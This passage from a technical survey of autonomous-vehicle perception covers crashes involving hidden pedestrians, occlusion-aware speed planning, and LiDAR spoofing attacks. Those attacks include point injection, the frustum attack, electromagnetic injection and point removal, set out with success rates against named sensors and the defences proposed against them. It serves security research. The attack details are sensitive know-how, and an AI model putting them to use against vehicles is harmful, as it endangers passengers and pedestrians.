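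Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January. It installed a fix two days after the crash and recalled the software on all 300 affected vehicles. The error occurred only when the software perceived both sections, the rear section then hid the front entirely, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Benchmarks that score single scans, like those for simulated corruption, cannot reveal a fault that depends on such a sequence.

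### The child behind the Suburban

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in March (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026), five southbound vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed the road quickly, between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo vehicle was coming the other way, so the Suburban, a large SUV, hid her until she emerged.

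NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's version is probably more reliable because it draws on video from the school and the vehicle.

The vehicle was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) before it braked, according to the NTSB, which has not published an impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 mph (10 km/h). The company's crash report to NHTSA lists 6 mph, according to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Both impact figures come from Waymo. The girl reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

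Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. With equally hard braking at 7 m/s², hitting her at 6 mph instead of 14 mph would mean braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. But the model puts the human in the same situation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached a school queue more slowly.

A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Steady braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount in every metre, so the distance that slowed the vehicle from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from √(17² − 6²) = 16 mph. The crash happened about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, on a stretch with a 25 mph limit. If the 15 mph limit had extended past the Suburban, a vehicle obeying it would probably have stopped in time, provided the girl had appeared at the same distance.

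NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to examine whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, how it behaved after the impact, and how Waymo's vehicles follow speed limits in school zones. The agency asked Waymo how its vehicles recognise school zones, children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A 9 November Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but gave no outcome.

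### Detecting partly hidden objects

Detectors cope with partial occlusion by learning typical shapes. Annotators draw a box around the whole car even if only one corner returned any points, so a network trained on these boxes learns to infer a full-sized car from a corner. This works less well when fewer points remain.

*ALIGN* (Baek, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on the nuScenes validation set with CMT-Large, a detector that combines LiDAR and cameras. The table shows the detector's mAP over all ten classes and its AP for three of them.

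| Visible part of the object | Share of labelled objects | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 19% | 25.9 | 49.7 | 56.8 | 15.5 |
| 40–60% | 10% | 33.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 43.3 |
| 60–80% | 15% | 50.8 | 79.3 | 71.0 | 65.5 |
| 80–100% | 56% | 75.6 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 81.4 |

The detector's overall mAP is 70.3, but it performs poorly on the one-fifth of objects that are mostly out of sight. nuScenes measures visibility from the cameras, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* explains, so an object in the lowest visibility group may still return LiDAR points from parts that no camera sees.

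The table probably exaggerates the decline. *AutoExpert* (2025), which presents an automatic method for labelling LiDAR recordings, uses recall instead of AP to analyse occlusion. The methods it compares do not predict how hidden an object is, so a false alarm cannot be assigned to a visibility level. If false alarms count against every level, they lower precision most in the levels with few real objects. Consistent with this, the four mAP scores average 58 when weighted by each level's share of objects, well below the overall 70.3. Hidden objects may also be farther away on average, which would lower their scores even without occlusion.

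Baek and colleagues also tried to improve detection of occluded objects. CMT starts from a set of candidate positions, called queries, and adjusts them towards objects, but many of its random starting positions are in empty space. Some other detectors start from the strongest signals on an overhead map, where hidden objects hardly show up. *ALIGN* first finds each object's visible outline in the camera image and selects the LiDAR points inside it. From the four points nearest the centre of the object's image box, it estimates a position p on the object's surface. It then moves this position away from the sensor by a typical depth d for that class:

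centre = p + d × p ÷ |p|.

For a car with its visible surface 20 m away and a depth offset of 2 m, the search starts 22 m away. Other queries start near clusters of LiDAR points and in the background, in case the outline is missing or merges two objects. This raised the mAP for the least visible objects from 25.9 to 27.3 and overall mAP by 0.8 points. The improvement is small compared with the gap of almost 50 points between the most and least visible objects.

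Detection also depends on which part of a person is hidden. *OBJVanish* (2025) reports that six LiDAR detectors missed, on average, 80.4% of pedestrians with the torso hidden, 78.1% with the feet hidden and 52.3% with the head hidden. A parked car usually leaves the head of a person behind it visible but hides the feet and much of the torso, the two parts whose loss caused the most misses. Cameras can help because they resolve a small visible part in far more detail than LiDAR. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) shows a scene in which a fusion detector finds a distant car behind a fence, the kind of object LiDAR-only methods struggle with, but one selected scene does not establish how often fusion helps.

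Using several scans also helps. *AutoExpert* combines them and tracks objects from one to the next, and it improves detection most for distant objects and for objects that are at most 20% visible. However, it works on recordings, while a moving vehicle has to decide immediately.

It is hard to choose how long a tracker should keep tracking a hidden object. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s behind a van 5 m long is out of sight for about 3.6 seconds. The tracker that Sun and colleagues built would drop this person after about a second. A tracker that keeps the track longer has to predict what the person does behind the van, and the prediction may be wrong, as it was with the Cruise bus. A safer method is to keep a range of possible positions that grows with time and shrinks as soon as a new measurement rules some of them out.

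### Choosing a speed for people who may be hidden

A LiDAR sensor sees little of the gap between two parked vehicles until it is almost alongside. Suppose the sensor passes 2 m to the side of an SUV, and a child stands in the gap, half a metre behind the SUV. When the sensor is still 7 m from the SUV's rear corner, it sees only the outermost 2 × 0.5 ÷ 7 = 0.14 m of the gap at the child's distance behind the SUV. From there, the child becomes visible only when about to step into the road.

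The vehicle can still choose its speed so that it could stop for a person who has not yet appeared. If someone could step out at a distance d, the stopping distance at speed v must not exceed d:

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d,

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v = a × (√(t² + 2d ÷ a) − t).

With d = 10 m, a reaction time t of 0.5 s and a braking deceleration a of 7 m/s², this is 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. The table also covers other distances and a slippery road where the vehicle can brake only half as hard.

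| Distance at which someone could step out | Dry road, 7 m/s² | Slippery road, 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 46 km/h |

A vehicle that passes the same spot at 50 km/h hits a person who steps out 10 m ahead at about 44 km/h.

The Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica hit the girl even though it was driving more slowly than the 32 km/h that the rule gives for 10 m. Assuming a half-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², the published speeds imply that she appeared about 7.4 m ahead, while the vehicle needed 7.9 m to stop. The hard part of applying the rule is choosing d, because someone can step out from a row of parked cars at any distance, even less than a metre.

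Some of these late appearances are harmless because the vehicle has already passed when the person reaches its path. At 32 km/h, a vehicle that does not brake covers its stopping distance of 10 m in 1.1 seconds. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s needs 1.4 seconds to cross 2 m of free space beside the vehicle's path, so the vehicle either stops in time or its front has already passed. A child who runs at 3 m/s needs only 0.7 seconds, and at some distances the vehicle can neither stop nor get past. To rule this out, the vehicle has to satisfy

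t + v ÷ (2a) ≤ w ÷ p,

where w is the width of the free space and p the person's speed. For the running child and a width of 2 m, the limit is about 8 km/h. With 3 m of free space, it rises to 25 km/h. Moving over by a metre therefore helps more than a large reduction in speed, if there is room, although a child could still run into the vehicle's side.

A robotaxi that slowed to 8 km/h past every parked car would be useless, because each kilometre would take more than seven minutes. At a steady 32 km/h, a kilometre takes about 40 seconds longer than at 50 km/h. That adds at most three or four minutes to a 5 km trip, and less in practice because of traffic lights and queues. A reasonable policy would use the lowest speeds only where the view is short and hidden people are likely, such as outside a school at drop-off time. This would add little time, and information about the queue and the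 school hours can be available to the vehicle in advance.

Slowing down in time also avoids sudden braking. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, which shortens its view from 50 m to 15 m. They ran the simulation with and without a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest. The car starts at about 50 km/h, aims for 54 km/h and can brake at up to 5 m/s². By the stopping formula, with the simulation's reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it must slow to about 41 km/h to be able to stop within 15 m.

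They compared three versions of the planning software. The first considers only visible objects, so it keeps its speed and cannot stop in time for the hidden vehicle. The second adds a safety filter that checks for possible hidden vehicles and intervenes when the car would otherwise be unable to stop for them. It brakes hard after two seconds, just in time if there is a vehicle behind the crest, but it also does this when the road is empty. The third includes possible hidden vehicles in its planning from the start, so it slows down gently beforehand and the filter never has to intervene.

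The third version recalculates its plan every 0.2 seconds from many possible speed profiles. It rejects a profile if the car would hit a visible vehicle that keeps to its predicted course. It also rejects a profile unless the car could still make an emergency stop safely, whatever the visible vehicles do and wherever a hidden one might be. From the rest, it chooses one that is smooth and close to the target speed. Planners of this kind can also narrow down where something might be hidden by keeping track of which areas were empty a moment ago, because nothing can have travelled far into them in that time.

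The guarantee assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey traffic rules. The scores for partly hidden objects show that the first assumption is unrealistic, and a child who runs across the road between queuing cars may break the second. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edges of the visible area as hidden too, to allow for detection errors, which would lower the speed further. Their assumptions suit ordinary traffic better. The researchers list three Waymo collisions between October 2023 and April 2024, one with a car hidden by a bus, one with a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck, and one with a left-turning vehicle hidden by an SUV.

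### Sensors on the roadside and in other vehicles

A sensor in another position can detect what is hidden from the vehicle and send its detections by radio. In Santa Monica, the girl got out of a car and walked along it before she crossed. A sensor on a pole might have detected her a few seconds before the Waymo vehicle could. At 27 km/h, three seconds of warning would give the vehicle 23 m of road, about three times the distance it needed to stop.

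A higher roadside sensor can see a child closer behind a vehicle. Suppose a sensor looks across an SUV 1.9 m tall, with the SUV's far edge 5 m away. From a height of 2.5 m, it sees the head of a child 1.3 m tall only if the child is at least 5 m behind the SUV. From 6 m, it sees the child's head from about 0.7 m behind the SUV. From 1.5 m, it cannot see the child over the SUV at any distance.

The number and arrangement of a LiDAR's laser beams also matter. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four roadside LiDARs with 16 to 128 beams on a 200 m campus road, with cars, bicycles and e-bikes passing the sensors at 10 km/h. In some runs, the target car drove behind a parked vehicle until it was partly or completely hidden. The 16- and 32-beam sensors lost their targets at shorter distances than the others. The 16-beam sensor's beams are 2° apart, which is about 1 m at a distance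 of 30 m, so only one or two of them hit a child there.

The 80-beam sensor performed about as well as the 128-beam one because both concentrate their beams on the road. If its beams were evenly spaced, the 80-beam sensor would have put only about a third as many on the target. Cui and colleagues also found that annotators could not reliably determine a target's position and size from fewer than 40 points, so a child who returns a dozen points may be as hard to identify from the roadside as from a car.

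Roadside sensors also have blind spots. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a roadside LiDAR that monitors up to five model vehicles. The detector PointPillars reached an AP of 97.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 80.2 at 0.7. Its errors often occurred in occluded areas or where points were sparse. Detecting small models in a tidy setting is much easier than detection on a real street, and neither this test nor *MR-LiDAR* shows how many collisions shared sensing would prevent.

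Shared sensing can therefore supplement careful driving but not replace it. Cities could start with school entrances and busy crossings, where sensors on one pole cover many hidden gaps. Other vehicles can also share what they detect, but only if they have suitable sensors and are in the right place. In Santa Monica, one of the queuing cars would have needed such equipment. A vehicle must not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the road is clear, because the roadside unit may have failed or have a blocked view itself.

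### Dirt, ice and damage on the sensor window

Dirt on the sensor's window counts as noise, but it works like an occlusion that travels with the vehicle. Thick mud or ice blocks the beams and leaves a gap in the scan. A thin film of salt or dust is harder to notice because nearby objects still look normal. The light passes through the film twice, so a film that lets 70% of the light through leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the signal. Since the signal also weakens with the square of the distance, the maximum range falls to 70% of its normal value, for example from 100 m to 70 m, and the vehicle loses the distant points it needs at higher speeds.

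A crack or deep scratch can also bend the beams. If it deflects a beam by 1°, the point from a car 50 m away appears almost 0.9 m to the side of its true position. Counting points does not reveal such errors, because the points are misplaced rather than missing.

A moving vehicle can detect a blocked patch on the sensor window by comparing scans. At 0.2° spacing, a patch 5° wide covers 25 columns. On a dry road, most of the downward beams in these columns should hit the ground nearby. If they return nothing for several seconds while the neighbouring columns work normally, the obstruction is almost certainly on the window rather than in the scene. A thin film requires a different test, such as checking whether the road's returns have weakened or whether the farthest points are closer than usual. A second LiDAR with an overlapping field of view makes both tests easier and can also reveal bent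 beams, since the two sensors will measure different positions for the same object.

Washer nozzles, jets of air and small wipers can remove dirt, and heating elements melt ice. After cleaning, the vehicle should repeat the test, because washer fluid can smear the dirt or freeze on the window. A vehicle with a cracked window has to go out of service until someone replaces the window.

Cameras only partly compensate for a blocked LiDAR, as in the benchmark tests with a lost field of view. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulated blocked cameras and blocked LiDAR. Losing LiDAR points hurt detection more than losing parts of the camera images, but clean camera images still helped when most of the LiDAR points were missing.

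Until the window is clean, the planning software can treat the blocked directions as areas where someone may be hiding and choose its speed by the same stopping rule. If the blocked patch faces forward and no other sensor covers that direction, the distance d is close to zero and the vehicle has to stop. In test cars, a safety driver can take over instead. Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which lists 11 times when an obstructed sensor view forced the driver to do so.

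## Phantom objects: laser spoofing that adds points

In a spoofing attack, someone sends false laser signals into a LiDAR so that its point cloud no longer matches the scene. Point injection is the form of spoofing that adds points where there is no object. If the detector mistakes these points for a car, the vehicle may brake hard. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of points that researchers could inject rose from about 60 to more than 16,000. Most researchers tested the sensor, the detector and the driving software separately, so success at one stage does not prove that the attack would work on a robotaxi in traffic.

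### How a false pulse becomes a point

After firing a pulse, a LiDAR sensor waits briefly for the echo. Its photodetector responds to any light of the right wavelength, so a simple sensor cannot distinguish its own echo from a pulse from another source. If a foreign pulse arrives during this wait, the sensor records a point in the direction of the beam. The later the pulse arrives, the farther away the point appears.

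Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, date the first such attack to 2015. It sent the sensor's own pulses back, so the false points always appeared farther away than the attacker. Later attacks relied on the fixed rhythm in which older sensors fire, because an attacker who can predict the next pulse can also make points appear nearer than the attacker, directly in front of the vehicle.

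For several years, the small number of false points limited these attacks. A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points across about 15° of the horizontal view, while spoofing equipment in 2019 could reliably inject only about 60 points within 8°.

### Sixty points against Baidu's software

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether so few points could still produce a false car. They spoofed a 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16 LiDAR in a laboratory. They inserted the false points into scans that Baidu had recorded on streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran the scans through Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

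In the first attempts at the attack, Apollo never reported an obstacle, whether the spoofed points were replayed unchanged, moved to 100 directions around the vehicle, or arranged in 100 random shapes. The detector treats a cluster of points in the wrong shape as clutter.

They then searched for shapes that would work, with full access to the neural network (a white-box attack). For each square of ground, Apollo's network outputs a confidence score and the probability that the square belongs to an obstacle. The search adjusted the false points to raise both numbers at a chosen place a few metres ahead of the vehicle, changing only what a laser can change, which is the cluster's direction, distance and height. A search from a single starting position often got stuck because small changes to the points changed the network's output abruptly. Starting from many positions raised the success rate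 from 18.9% to 43.3%, averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points. With 60 points, the success rate reached about 75%.

The false cars also persisted across scans, which matters because a tracker can ignore a phantom that appears in only one. When Cao and colleagues kept the same 60 points in the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, the attack still worked in more than 75% of them on average.

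In one successful attack with 20 injected points, Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283 points because it had added returns from the road. Before detection, Apollo also converts the point cloud into a flat grid with only a few numbers per square, which loses most of the height information. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend removing the road's returns first and giving the network more detail about height.

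### What the vehicle does about a phantom

Cao and colleagues replayed the attack in Apollo's simulator, where a vehicle travelling at 43 km/h stopped within a second. This would take a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which real tyres could not achieve. The simulator has no physics engine and moves the vehicle exactly as the software plans, so the result shows that the software decided to brake, not how a real vehicle would move. At 7 m/s², the vehicle would stop in about 1.7 seconds and 10 m.

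The main danger is again a rear-end collision. At 43 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 18 m to avoid one. The braking can also hurt passengers, especially those not wearing seat belts.

In a second simulation, the phantom appeared in front of a vehicle waiting at a red light, and the vehicle stayed there after the light turned green. By default, Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle only if it is at least 15 m away, and the phantom was closer. An attacker could block a junction this way without hurting anyone, and a standing vehicle is easier to target than a moving one.

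Defences against phantom objects have to establish within a fraction of a second whether an object is real. Making the vehicle less likely to brake would be the wrong fix, because a real obstacle 5 m ahead demands the same reaction, and ignoring a real child is far worse than stopping for a phantom car.

False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, which many systems calculate by matching each scan to earlier ones or to a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) injects points that change over time to disturb this matching, even in cities, where buildings normally provide plenty of landmarks. The paper's defence compares the matching result with the motion that the vehicle's inertial sensors measure. These sensors drift over time, but a laser cannot falsify their readings because they do not use light from outside the vehicle.

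### Why a few points pass for a car

The points that Cao and colleagues optimised in 2019 worked only on the network they were optimised for. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) took 20 clusters of points that fooled a later version of Apollo and tested them on PointPillars and PointRCNN, but none fooled either detector. They then looked for a weakness that all three detectors shared and found one in how they handle real cars.

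Detectors learn to draw a full-sized box around a few points because distant and half-hidden cars return only a few. But such a sparse cluster is plausible only far away or behind another object. An unobstructed car 6 m ahead should return about 2,000 points.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the detectors had learned this difference. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI scans and moved them to between 5 and 8 m ahead of the vehicle, leaving out the objects that had hidden the cars. All three detectors still found every car, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in nearly all cases. The same happened with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 m away. One cluster of only 38 points, less than 5° wide, fooled all three detectors.

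The reason is that a convolutional network responds most strongly to patterns within a small area, so it judges the cluster without checking whether anything stands in front of it. Detectors also treat a given shape much the same wherever it appears, which normally helps them learn from fewer examples.

An attacker therefore needs no access to the detector (a black-box attack) and can copy the points of a half-hidden car. Sun and colleagues took clusters of such points from KITTI, generated others from a 3D car model, and inserted them digitally into about 15,000 KITTI scans. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on each detector. They also recorded two clusters, of 47 and 140 points, from a real laser attack on a VLP-16 in their laboratory. When inserted into KITTI scans, these succeeded in 88% of cases on Apollo, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. This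 test did not include a laser attack on the road.

The attack's success rate rose with the average precision of PointPillars and PointRCNN during training. Sun and colleagues also tried training the detectors on scans with false cars in them. This lowered the success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but it also lowered both detectors' precision by more than 10 points on KITTI's hardest objects, which are mostly hidden. A detector that uses only the points in the cluster can't reject sparse false cars without also rejecting sparse real ones.

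### Looking for the shadow

A real car blocks the laser, so almost no points come back from behind it. A phantom casts no such shadow, but the detectors do not use this difference. Sun and colleagues wrote a program called CARLO that uses it in two tests to check each box after detection.

The quick test looks at the cone of beams that passes from the sensor through the box and calculates

g = points behind the box ÷ all points in the cone.

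Suppose a real car 6 m ahead would block 2,000 beams, but a phantom there has only 60 points. If 1,400 of the other 1,940 beams hit the road or buildings behind the box and 200 hit the road in front of it, g is 1,400 ÷ (1,400 + 200 + 60), or 84%. For a real car, g is small because only a few beams pass through the windows or over the roof.

The thorough test divides the box into cells 25 cm wide and calculates

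f = cells that a beam has crossed unhindered ÷ all cells in the box.

The inside of a real car is mostly hidden from the sensor, so f stays low. This test separates real cars from false ones better than the quick test does, but it takes about 100 milliseconds per box, compared with 5. CARLO therefore runs it only on boxes that the quick test leaves in doubt, which brings the average to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. At that rate, checking 20 cars one after another would take 170 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans at ten scans a second.

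CARLO lowered the attack's average success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. The attack cut PointPillars' average precision for cars of moderate difficulty from 76.87 to 56.69. With CARLO it was 78.60, slightly higher than without an attack, because CARLO also removed ordinary false alarms, such as a flower bed mistaken for a car.

At most 0.5% of the boxes that CARLO rejected were real cars. Sun and colleagues consider these errors harmless because all of the cars were at least 40 m away. They are harmless at town speeds, but a vehicle travelling faster than about 73 km/h needs more than 40 m to stop, so deleting a real car at that distance on a motorway could cause a crash.

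Their other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), trains the detector to use the same evidence. An additional network processes the scan as a range image, where points from the phantom and the background appear side by side. It estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle and passes these probabilities to the detector. SVF cut the attack's average success rate to 2.3%, but it requires retraining the detector and lowered PointPillars' precision on clean scans from 76.87 to 74.12.

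Both defences rely on phantoms being sparse. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker could inject about 1,500 points in the right places, the software could not tell the phantom from a car, and that the vehicle should then brake.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found two further weaknesses in CARLO. The check hardly lowered the success rate of phantoms 30 m away, because fewer beams cross a distant box and a sparse cluster there looks normal. An attacker could also make a phantom appear at 40 m and bring it closer from scan to scan, so that the vehicle is already tracking it before the check becomes effective.

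An attacker can also use the check to hide real cars. Scattering false points behind a car makes the beams seem to pass through it, so CARLO deletes its box. This worked on more than 40% of cars 50 m away. A safety check that can delete detections creates this risk, so it would be safer to keep the doubtful box and let the planning software brake more gently while it waits for further scans, provided there is enough room to stop.

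Hallyburton and colleagues also tested ShadowCatcher, a defence that looks for unusual features in the region behind each box. It performed worse than its developers had reported. The developers had tuned it on their test data and used the objects' true boxes instead of a detector's output, which contains errors.

### A phantom in line with a real car

Cameras offer another check, because a laser aimed at the LiDAR adds nothing to the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues injected false cars at arbitrary places to test detectors that combine both sensors. The attack's success rate was generally below 5% on three of them. A fourth, EPNet, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on unaltered KITTI scans.

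This protection disappears if the attacker places the false points carefully. A single camera shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere in a region that widens with distance from the camera. False points inside that region, whether nearer or farther than the real car, are consistent with the image. Hallyburton and colleagues call this the frustum attack, after the region's shape, a pyramid with its top cut off.

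In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 points. The attack added 20 points in a random pattern about 7 m behind it. The fusion detector placed its box at the false points and reported no car at the true position. Random clusters worked about as well as copies of real cars, since the image already supplied the evidence for a car.

A displaced car can be as dangerous as a phantom that causes hard braking. Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h, and the detector reports the car at 32 m, farther away than it is. The vehicle reacts after half a second and brakes just hard enough to stop within 32 m, at a little under 4 m/s². It hits the car at about 26 km/h, although harder braking would have stopped it in 21 m.

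The main results come from more than 75 million simulated attacks on KITTI scans, using between 2 and 200 false points against three LiDAR detectors and four fusion detectors. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 m away, at least one combination of point count and distance produced a false detection. At 35 m, the right combination also made about half of the real cars disappear from the output of every detector except EPNet. These figures are upper limits, because they count a car as vulnerable if any combination works, and an attacker on the road would not know which one to use.

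Hallyburton and colleagues also showed on a real VLP-16 that they could move a false cluster back and forth behind a parked car while the LiDAR and the attacker were stationary. They repeated this with a moving target car, but not with a moving attacker. In a simulator, false points that moved steadily over many scans deceived Apollo's tracking and control.

The shadow test also fails here, because a phantom behind a real car lies in that car's shadow. Few beams reach the space behind the phantom, so the test does not flag it. But the real car's points are still in the scan, and no box covers them. Planning software that treats any solid cluster of points on the road as an obstacle, even without a box, would still brake for the real car.

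Fusion protects a vehicle only against errors that the other sensor can detect. A single camera can reveal a false object in an empty lane but not a false distance. Radar can measure distance independently, as can two cameras mounted apart, at least at short range. A vehicle that compares these distances with the LiDAR's could detect that a car appears at the wrong distance, though radar's coarse angular resolution may make it unclear which object it measured.

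### Shaped phantoms and newer sensors

The defences relied on phantom objects having few points, but spoofing lasers improved. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reports injecting up to 4,200 points, about 20 times as many as earlier work, and producing chosen shapes physically instead of inserting them into recordings. Its tests covered two commercial LiDARs and three detectors, and included an attack from one vehicle on another. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), one form of the attack replays the recorded points of a real object, which requires no knowledge of the detector. Another form uses adversarial optimisation so that it needs fewer points.

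Sato and colleagues went further on the VLP-16, injecting more than 6,000 false points across more than 80°. That is three times as many points as a real car returns at close range, so an attacker can imitate the whole car. Defences that look for missing points would then have little to detect. However, the false points were off by about 10 cm within a scan, and the same point shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. At ten scans a second, a fake parked car would appear to jump about at 3.5 m/s, which a tracker could treat as a warning sign.

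Nearly all earlier experiments had used the VLP-16, which came out in 2016. Sato and colleagues examined nine LiDARs and report injection results for seven of them:

| Sensor | Generation | Feature that hinders spoofing | False points | Chosen shape possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | older | none | 6,523 | yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | older | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | no |
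| Livox Horizon | newer | randomised timing | 19,182 | no |
| Robosense Helios | newer | randomised timing | 3,203 | no |
| Intel L515 | newer | randomised timing | 321 | no |
| Ouster OS1-32 | newer | randomised timing | 28 | no |
| Hesai XT32 | newer | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | no |

Deliberately shaped phantoms worked only on the VLP-16, so the attacks of 2019 and 2020 do not carry over directly to newer vehicles. Shaped phantoms failed even on the other older sensor, the VLP-32c, which fires two lasers at the same moment. One false pulse reaches both receivers, so false points always appear in pairs at the same distance.

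A LiDAR with randomised timing slightly varies when it fires each pulse. Manufacturers introduced this to stop LiDARs on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with one another. The sensor knows when it fired, so it still measures real objects correctly, but an attacker has to guess the timing. Variations of 20 nanoseconds scatter the false points over 3 m along the beam, which destroys any shape they were meant to form. If the timing varies too little, some false points still get through.

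Pulse fingerprinting gives the sensor's light a pattern that changes unpredictably, and the sensor accepts only echoes with the matching pattern. This addresses the original weakness most directly, because the sensor no longer treats every pulse as its own. The XT32 still registered 113 false points, about 2% of the points in the affected part of the scan. Apollo was fooled by 60, but those formed an optimised cluster, whereas the XT32's false points were scattered at random. Sato and colleagues conclude that both features may protect less than researchers had expected.

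As a further check, the sensor can skip a pulse at random and keep its receiver on. Any light that arrives then must come from another source. Cao and colleagues list this among their defences but warn that randomness makes the sensor more complex and can reduce its performance. Narrowing the angle or the band of wavelengths that the receiver accepts also blocks some false light, but reduces detection range and sensitivity.

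Randomly scattered points rarely form a convincing car, but they can replace the points of a real one. Newer sensors are therefore still vulnerable to attacks that remove objects, even where attempts to add phantom objects with a chosen shape fail.

Whatever the sensor, the attacker has to keep the laser on a small moving target. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires this precise, continuous interaction. A brief attack, or one on a waiting vehicle, is therefore more likely than a long one in flowing traffic.

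### Interference instead of light

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at a security conference in 2025) uses electromagnetic waves to add points, so the attack does not have to go through the sensor's window. The wiring inside a LiDAR acts as an unintended antenna, and a suitable signal creates a voltage in the receiving circuit that looks like an echo. The electronics then calculate a point from it as they would from a real echo.

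On the VLP-16, this produced more than 16,000 false points, over half of all the points in one scan, compared with about 3,000 for laser attacks at the same rotation speed. The waves affect the sensor from almost every direction, whereas a laser reaches only the receivers that face it. The false points formed a wall all around the LiDAR. Jin and colleagues also produced the shape of a pedestrian on both the VLP-16 and the Robosense RS-16.

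They list the RS-16 as a sensor with randomised timing, which by Sato and colleagues' reasoning should prevent a stable shape. Its timing may vary too little to do so. The result is a reason to test each sensor model rather than rely on a feature listed in its data sheet.

Jin and colleagues judged the injected points by their number and shape. They did not report whether a detector recognized the injected pedestrian as a person, so this result is weaker evidence of danger to traffic than the laser experiments that included a detector. They did test detectors on a milder effect, in which interference shifts real points by up to 10 cm, and in simulation five detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision. The interference can also erase points or, on two of the five sensors tested, switch the LiDAR off.

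The main limit of the method is its range, which Jin and colleagues put at about 4 m, compared with more than 30 m for lasers. An attacker would have to drive close to the vehicle or wait where it stops. Jin and colleagues have not tested the attack on a commercial self-driving vehicle, whose other sensors and safety functions might catch it.

The shadow test would probably not expose such a wall, since a dense ring of points leaves few beams to pass through. Cameras would expose it, because a wall that appears from one scan to the next on an open road has no counterpart in the image. Pulse fingerprinting should still help, as a false signal in the circuit also needs the right pattern, but Jin and colleagues tried injection only on sensors that send plain single pulses. Filters in front of the lens do not block radio waves. Jin and colleagues instead propose metal shielding, electronic filters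 that remove frequencies the sensor does not need, and circuits that compare two wires and cancel any disturbance common to both. All five sensors were commercial products that had passed electromagnetic interference tests, and Jin and colleagues suggest updating the test standards to cover deliberate attacks.

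## Vanishing objects: laser spoofing that removes points

Point-removal spoofing makes the LiDAR points of a real object disappear. While a phantom object makes a vehicle brake unnecessarily, a removal attack can make it drive into a person its LiDAR would otherwise have detected. Until 2025, researchers had shown such attacks only on sensors that stood still or moved at walking pace, so it was unclear whether they could endanger a car at road speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested one on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The attack hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was about 20 m away, roughly its braking distance.

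### How foreign light erases real returns

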